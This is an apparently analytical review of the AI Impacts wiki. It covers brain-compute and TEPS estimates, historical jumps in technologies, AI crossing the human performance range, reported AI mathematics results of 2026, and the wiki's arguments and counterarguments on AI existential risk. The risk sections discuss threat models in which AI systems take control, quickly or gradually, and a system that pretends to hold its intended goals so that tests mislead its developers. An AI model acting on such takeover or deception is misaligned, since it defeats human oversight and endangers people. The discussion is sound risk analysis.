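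AI Impacts (2016), an older estimate of world capacity now marked as out of date, used a median figure of 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a brain. It calculated that all the computers in the world at the end of 2015 could have run the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 extra human minds. Dividing the 2023 total by the same figure gives about 4,000 minds. Using 10¹³ FLOPS per brain gives 400 million, and using 10²⁵ gives less than a thousandth of one. Better data on chips would do little to narrow this range, because it comes from the different figures for the brain.

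AI Impacts therefore tried measuring communication, the movement of information within a computer or brain, instead of calculation. Communication is often the bottleneck in very large computers, and AI Impacts suspects the same is true of the brain. It estimates that the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on communication. Communication is also easier to count than calculation, because most long-distance messages in the brain are spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send.

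The unit is TEPS, traversed edges per second. The benchmark that defines it, Graph500, has a computer search a huge random network of points and links, and measures how many links it follows each second. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), the group treated neurons as the points and synapses, the connections between neurons, as the links. Each time a spike crosses a synapse, that counts as one traversal:

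brain TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

AI Impacts does not state the firing rates it used, but its results imply 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Its comparison machine was Sequoia, which topped the November 2014 list at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* gives the price as $0.26 an hour for a billion TEPS.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
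| Spikes per second (implied) | 0.1 | 2 |
| Brain TEPS | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain relative to Sequoia | 0.8 times | 28 times |
| Cost per hour of matching the brain | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Years from 2015 until it costs $100 an hour | 7 | 13 |

The last row assumes that TEPS per dollar grow tenfold every four years. At the low estimate the price has to fall by a factor of 47, and 4 × log₁₀(47) is about 7 years. At the high estimate it has to fall by a factor of 1,700, which takes about 13. (The summary at the top of the page has "seven to fourteen".)

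The comparison depends on several assumptions. AI Impacts ignored communication inside neurons, which would make the brain's figure too low. It assumed that a spike carries about as much information as one traversal, and one of the page's authors expects the error from this to be less than a factor of two. It also assumed that synapses fire as often on average as neurons do, which would be wrong if busier neurons have more connections. The largest benchmark network also had a different shape from the brain's, with about 20 times as many points as the brain has neurons but only about 32 links per point, against 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron in the brain. AI Impacts argues that this matters little because the work depends mainly on the number of links.

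Those are reasonable simplifications for an estimate that already spans a factor of 35. The weakest part is the growth rate, which AI Impacts inferred from the trend in FLOPS because there were too few TEPS measurements to show a trend.

Later hardware supports the first half of the page better than the second. NVIDIA has reported a record of 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 of its H100 chips, about 17 times Sequoia's speed and well inside the estimated range for the brain. That is about 50 billion TEPS per chip. Assuming, for illustration, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, a billion TEPS cost about 4 cents an hour, or six to seven times less than in 2015. At the growth rate AI Impacts assumed, the price should have fallen a hundredfold by 2023. Matching even the low estimate for the brain would take about 360 chips and cost $720 an hour, and the page's forecast was that this cost would reach $100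 in 2022. A rental price includes profit and the 2015 price didn't, and record-setting machines may not be the cheapest source of TEPS, but both effects would have to be large to close the gap with the forecast.

People with hardware as fast as a brain would also still need to learn how to build a mind with it. But AI Impacts' comparison of natural and engineered flight suggests that AI may not need to match the brain's energy efficiency to be useful. Aeroplanes have been useful for over a century without matching the monarch butterfly's efficiency.

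### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' largest historical dataset covers discontinuities, which are jumps in a technology's performance above its past trend. The group wanted a base rate for such jumps to inform the dispute over whether AI will advance suddenly as it nears human level.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group chose its cases. It gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly, through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, and a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion it pursued, it looked for a metric with enough historical data. Possible metrics for the cotton gin, for example, include the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it, and the number of injuries. AI Impacts avoided metrics that someone could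 contrive to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one street. About fifty suggestions remain uninvestigated or unfinished.

It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms. Past progress is the average rate between the first and last points of the period a researcher judged to be the current trend. The formula subtracts the time that passed, so a jump of a hundred years' progress after a century of stagnation counts as zero. Jumps of at least ten years are "substantial" and jumps of at least a hundred are "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

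AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) covers superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 140 years. Another material reached 105 kelvin soon afterwards. The additional 12 kelvin would have taken 29 years at the old rate, but AI Impacts counts only 10 because the trend now included the earlier jump.

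AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
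| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1958 | Speed of military payloads | 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

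Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. AI Impacts (2015) counts jumps by metric in its overview of the project, so an event can appear more than once. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years across 38 metrics. Of these jumps, 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Twelve of the metrics (32%) had at least one large, robust jump.

That 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps. It acknowledges this, describing the cases as "heavily skewed" and their frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It also says the data probably contain many minor errors.

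The figure is also limited as a forecast because it is the share of metrics that jumped at any point in their recorded history, which for some spans many centuries. Someone forecasting AI usually wants the chance of a jump in a particular period, such as the few years before human-level AI, and for most metrics that chance would be much lower.

The size of a jump can depend on which curve a researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which curves upwards faster. It is on the list of ten because AI Impacts normally considers only straight lines and exponentials. The places of the superconductor and the atomic bomb on the list seem to depend less on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) still puts the bomb's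 jump at over 3,000 years on a straight-line trend.

The atomic bomb better illustrates how much the choice of metric matters. It was thousands of times more powerful by weight than any earlier explosive, but it may not have delivered more energy per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of making a bomb from it.

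The base rate of large jumps varies a lot between types of metric, so it matters which type AI most resembles. AI Impacts found large jumps, robust or not, in 11 of the 16 metrics it classed as product features and in none of the six it classed as proxies for product performance. The dataset also includes two direct measures of AI. Ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition also had no such jump when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won a major contest in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

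### How long AI took to pass people

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) also starts from AlexNet, and measures how long AI took to get from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. If the gap between the two levels is small, AI might go from clumsy to superhuman at a task before people have adjusted.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the test, a person or program makes five guesses at what a picture shows and is right if any of them matches the label. AI Impacts had five untrained people try it, and they got 74% to 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. For trained people, AI Impacts used the score of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, which was 94.9%. A Microsoft program reached 95.5% in 2015. Programs therefore took three years to go from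 passing the median beginner to passing the trained annotator, after at least 14 years of doing worse than beginners.

Both ends of this range depend on very few people. If AI Impacts had used the best of its five volunteers as the beginner, AlexNet would not have reached beginner level, and AI would have crossed the range even faster. AI might have taken longer to surpass real experts at the task, if there were any.

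Other tasks took much longer. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI needed over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman in English draughts, and about 20 years to reach a high professional level in the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index to these studies, also lists chess, Go and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The studies cover few tasks, mostly board and video games, and the times vary widely, so they are better for showing that AI can cross the range of human performance quickly than for predicting how long the next crossing will take.

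### Mathematical conjectures and the proofs of 2026

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) used mathematics as a stand-in for research problems in AI. Bergal reasoned that if open theoretical problems in AI are like those in mathematics, the time mathematicians have needed to solve theirs is a reasonable first guess for how long AI researchers will need.

AI Impacts had listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates when somebody posed and resolved them, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that also makes use of unsolved conjectures, by counting each as having lasted at least this long. The share still open after t years closely fits

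S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

On this curve, half of all conjectures remain open after 117 years. An open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in the next 10 years and a 26% chance in the next 50, however long it has already been open.

Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures mainly because they were solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short, or because they were especially hard, which would make it too long. The list leaves out minor problems that experts settle in a few months, so it is a poor guide to ordinary research questions, in AI or elsewhere.

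AI has since undermined the main assumption, that the rate stays constant. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) describes a November 2025 paper in which mathematicians working with AI got results in a day or two that might have taken a specialist months. But in the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao described the successes as scattered among many unreported failures.

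Bigger results followed within weeks. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Noga Alon of Princeton called this arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three other Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists AI results that include a resolution, in every dimension, of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes.

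At Bergal's rate, about 0.6% of open conjectures are solved each year, or roughly one every 20 months from a list of a hundred. The AI results can't be converted into a new half-life, because many of the problems may not be famous enough for Bergal's list and nobody has published how many others the models failed to solve. But the old curve now only shows how long people took without this kind of help. A forecaster who used it today would expect far too little progress on problems in mathematics, and probably on theoretical problems in AI too, since the same models can work on those.

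The wiki's *Capabilities of state-of-the-art AI, 2024* has become outdated even faster. AI systems didn't come close to the best high-school students in mathematics competitions until 2025, according to Understanding AI. The page can still serve as a baseline for measuring what has changed since 2024.

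## The pages on arguments about AI risk

The wiki's data can help estimate when advanced AI might arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. A group of pages covers that question. The front page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, opens by saying that the balance of evidence points to a substantial existential risk, though no argument is conclusive.

### How the cluster is laid out

The front page has a four-step version of the main argument, then groups the others under four scenarios. In the first, AI agents with bad goals take control. In the others, AI empowers people with bad goals, someone accidentally causes a catastrophe with a technology AI helped develop, or AI intensifies competition until it produces an outcome nobody wanted. Arguments under the first scenario come with a short "apparent status". AI Impacts' *Scenario*, the page on malign agents, rates the argument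 from competent agents as the most suggestive, "though not watertight". It adds that the risk depends strongly on a reader's estimate, before hearing any argument, of the chance that something would destroy the world.

AI Impacts called the cluster "partially complete" in early 2023, and it still is. The front page carries a notice that it may be incoherent or inaccurate, and its conclusion is a single sentence about "this scenario", apparently left over from the page on malign agents. *Will advanced AI be agentic?* is a stub that repeats three reasons from the page above it. A link to a planned page on how hard it is to find acceptable goals for AI leads only to a message that the topic does not exist yet.

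In 2024 the group built a second version around AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The group moved the main argument there and changed its name from "malign" to "non-aligned" agents, which fits better because the argument doesn't require ill will. According to AI Impacts' sitemap, the new folder has separate pages for seven of the list's ten arguments.

### The argument from competent agents

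The most developed of these pages is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*. It starts from two assumptions. People will at some point build superhuman AI, meaning systems that can match any human at nearly every task and do much better at some. And nobody will take special action to reduce the risk. There are three premises:

1. At least some superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
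2. The outcomes those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
3. A world in which most superhuman AI systems have bad goals will very probably turn out badly.

AI Impacts concludes that creating superhuman AI is likely, by default, to lead to a future as bad as extinction.

Splitting up the argument lets people find where they disagree. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* considers all three claims likely, but checks the objections to each one because giving up any of the claims would change the author's overall view of the risk.

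The wiki page has seven objections. The blog post *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) covers all of them at greater length. AI Impacts describes the post as "sixteen weaknesses" in the argument. Grace wrote it as a step towards making wiki pages, before reviewing what others had written.

Another wiki page, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), bears on the first assumption. It lists published arguments that known techniques, mainly deep learning and reinforcement learning, won't be enough without "qualitatively new ideas". Even if those arguments are right, they only suggest a later date, since the assumption is that superhuman AI arrives "at some point". Since the page was written, descendants of those methods have produced the mathematical results of 2026, so any argument that they could never do original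 mathematics has failed. Whether current methods can reach HLMI is still open, because the page uses the survey's definition, which includes physical work.

### Would AI systems pursue goals?

AI Impacts calls a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. It expects some superhuman systems to be goal-directed because such behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and "coherence arguments" may imply that slightly goal-directed systems become more so.

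The objection is that useful goal-directedness may be much milder than the dangerous kind. AI Impacts gives the example of a horse, which is weakly goal-directed and probably worth more than a horse that zealously optimised for something. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier. A commenter on her post replies that competition will favour more zealous systems, because an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor.

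This is probably the most important objection to the first premise. AI Impacts' definition is loose enough that the premise is easy to accept, but the second premise relies on systems that persistently seek power.

A **coherence argument** shows that someone with inconsistent preferences can lose things they value for nothing. Suppose a person prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Starting with an apple, they would pay a little to swap it for a quince, then pay again to swap the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money. According to these arguments, anyone who avoids all such losses must be maximising expected utility. That means giving every outcome a value, weighting it by its probability and choosing the action with the highest average.

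AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains why this doesn't show that advanced AI will be coherent. To become coherent by itself, a system would have to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to matter, want to avoid them and be able to change its own preferences. Even then, its first repair might not work. In her 2022 post, Grace describes a mind that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. If it lowers oranges to the level of pears, its preferences are still circular.

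Coherence also doesn't logically require goals in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the ground is coherent if it values exactly that series of twitches. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a blog post that the wiki page quotes, Grace (2021) argued against Shah that a creature becoming more coherent usually keeps its aims and wastes less in pursuing them. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It then acts more consistently towards the same ends, which makes it look more goal-directed.

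On the wiki, AI Impacts accepts that this pressure exists for systems that already have preferences, but says it may often be too weak to matter. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the stronger claim that powerful and general enough optimisation should remove any incoherence people could predict. The mathematics is also disputed. Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists posts titled "There are no coherence theorems" and "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem".

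### Would the goals be bad?

AI Impacts supports the second premise by arguing that good goals are harder to find than bad ones. Nobody has fully described what any person wants, and most other goals would give a system reasons to seek knowledge and power. A goal such as "increase company.com revenue" could be profitable for a while and very harmful later. Developers also have no reliable way to give a system a specific goal. Even if they did, they would choose different goals from one another, and the safer systems might not be the ones that sell.

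The reply is that an AI's goals may only need to be close to human values. People's values differ, and an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having another person in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, might lead to a future that repeats a single perfect moment. Grace compares such an omission to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators trained on photographs almost never do.

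Another commenter under her post points out that anyone can see whether a face has a nose, but values are not directly observable. An AI that learned values from behaviour would also learn from people's mistakes. Grace acknowledges that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence that its goals were close enough to the intended ones.

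She also objects that AI systems with short-term goals would have little reason to take over the world. Similarly, a player who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them has no reason to gather resources first.

### Could AI take control?

AI Impacts describes two ways AI systems could take control, one fast and one slow. A superhuman system might destroy humanity quickly, either by using very powerful technologies or after a cycle of self-improvement. Or such systems might gradually accumulate power and resources because they are more intelligent than people.

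Grace doubts that intelligence is worth that much on its own, since people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. AI systems might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust, and their wages might go to their owners. They should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and in some tasks there may be little room to do better than people, just as forks, in AI Impacts' example, already provide most of the value a fork can.

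These objections are stronger against the fast route than the slow one. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, and she accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run. A commenter adds that if AI is better than a human, two AIs will outperform a human with an AI assistant.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument as written on the wiki has a gap. Its first two premises establish only that *some* superhuman systems will probably have terrible goals, while the third is about a world where *most* of them do. Grace's 2022 version avoids this gap because its first premise is about any given system and its third is about most goal-directed systems. To close the gap, AI Impacts would have to show that most superhuman systems will be goal-directed, or that a minority with bad goals could defeat the rest. AI Impacts makes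 a similar point in its own first objection, which is that the outcome depends on how much badly motivated AI there is.

The uncertainty in the premises also compounds. To use invented numbers, if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 51%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. AI Impacts gives no figures. It says only that the conclusion has "non-negligible probability", which is weaker than the conclusion's own word, "likely". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a similar case into six premises.

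Grace also applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and they can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to end humanity. A defender can answer that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough. She says the argument should then mention those differences. That seems easy to do, at least for the first difference.

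In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) concluded that existing work answers Grace's objections or that they disappear if the argument is changed slightly. They think current methods of aligning AI are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace had concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

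### Would progress jump near human level?

The fast route is more plausible if AI improves suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines whether it will, and shows the wiki's method better than the unfinished risk pages do. Grace introduced the page in a blog post, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explaining that the debate had rarely changed anyone's mind and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations.

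On the wiki page, AI Impacts first estimates how often technologies in general jump ahead of their trends, then considers eleven reasons AI might be different. For most of these reasons, it gives a counterargument, a verdict and a note on what would change its mind.

| Why AI might jump | AI Impacts' reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdid other apes after a small evolutionary change | Evolution wasn't optimising for what humans are good at | Weak, but research could change this |
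| Bigger brains seem to bring large gains, so more hardware might too | Developers would already be using a lot of hardware | Weak, but research could change this |
| AI improves AI in a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Counterargument holds for now |
| Intelligence depends on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
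| Developers can copy a finished system many times | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse | Rests on a confusion |
| Finding a design takes more computing than running it, so many copies can run at once | Same reply as for copying | Weak, though a stronger form may exist |
| A new technology can start at a high level | An important gain would also show up in older, broader measures | Unlikely |
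| AlphaZero, a game-playing program, may have been a jump | One case would not say much | Not investigated |
| A system that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | People can often use a machine's strengths earlier | Countered, with exceptions |
| Small technical gains can cross a threshold of value | Developers spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which offsets the gain | Weak |
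| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | People's abilities vary, and so do tasks | Weak |

AI Impacts finds no compelling reason to put the probability of a large jump "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies", but it considers the question open because many thinkers disagree.

The group reached that verdict before it finished its research on past technologies. The page mentions about five verified jumps of more than ten years, but the later dataset has 88. Even allowing for how AI Impacts picked its cases, "extremely low" is hard to justify from the wiki's data.

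Evidence on the last row of the table is mixed. AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow. AI took three years to cross that range in image recognition and more than 30 years in draughts.

The mathematics results of 2026 are harder to interpret because they could reflect either a jump or very fast continuous progress, and telling which would require a measured trend. This distinction matters for the whole page, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also stresses it. AI Impacts acknowledges that a feedback loop of self-improvement would not strictly count as a discontinuity, even if it looked like one to the people living through it. So someone could accept every verdict in the table and still expect very little warning.

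### Large impacts and the other arguments

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) is much less persuasive. It argues in five steps that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence, because AI will probably have a large effect on the world and on humanity's long-term path, large developments tend to be more worth influencing, and AI looks possible to influence. Despite the title, this is an argument for working on AI, not an argument that AI is an existential risk. AI Impacts also objects that "development" is undefined. Another year of global agriculture, for example, would also have enormous effects.

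The newer list has a shorter version that does at least reach the subject of risk: AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Apart from this and the argument from competent agents, the list has eight arguments, each with objections:

- **Second species:** humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so a more capable "species" would dominate humans. But elephants are much cleverer than beetles and haven't obviously dominated them.
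- **Loss of control via inferiority:** people will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better. But people already own software far superior to themselves without losing power to it.
- **Loss of control via speed:** events may move too fast for people to make real choices. But AI may also help people to act faster.
- **Human non-alignment:** people with vastly more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic. But this applies to anything that empowers people.
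- **Catastrophic tools:** AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. But technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon.
- **Powerful black boxes:** developers don't understand the mechanisms inside AI systems, so accidents are more likely. But the accidents may not be large enough to threaten humanity.
- **Multi-agent dynamics:** AI will intensify competition that harms everyone. But its effect on the many competitive situations in the world is unclear.
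- **Expert opinion:** experts often give a substantial probability of extinction or something similar. But most of them have no proven skill at forecasting.

These can't simply be added together, because several describe the same catastrophe in different terms.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presented the list on the AI Impacts blog on 13 August. The post is a snapshot of the wiki page with reader polls added, and it links to the wiki for the current version. The two differ slightly. The wiki names people who "probably endorse" an argument, while the post names people who have "favorably discussed" it. For expert opinion, the wiki's example is 5%, and the post's is 0.4% to 5%.

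One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was concerned about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained that concern very well. A commenter on the blog asked how the types of risk differ in what people could do about them.

### Could people leave dangerous AI unbuilt?

The main argument assumes that nobody takes special action, such as choosing not to build dangerous systems. That choice is realistic only if people sometimes turn down very valuable technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where they did so out of concern for harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The wiki page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the case studies, and the blog post *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a summary.

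Nuclear power is one of three cases the group has investigated. AI Impacts estimates that some countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion a year by resisting it, and that it could have saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The page dates this resistance from the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987, and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut down its reactors. AI Impacts attributes the resistance to a mixture of political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and "warning shots".

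A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objects that the benefits of AI are much easier to obtain than those of nuclear power, so strict regulation would be harder to pass. A company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. The commenter adds that accidents with AI might change public opinion.

A country that gives up nuclear power avoids the risk from its own reactors even if its neighbours keep theirs, but giving up AI would not protect it from a superhuman AI built by someone else. AI Impacts also collected only cases of restraint, so its examples show that people sometimes resist large incentives, but not how often.
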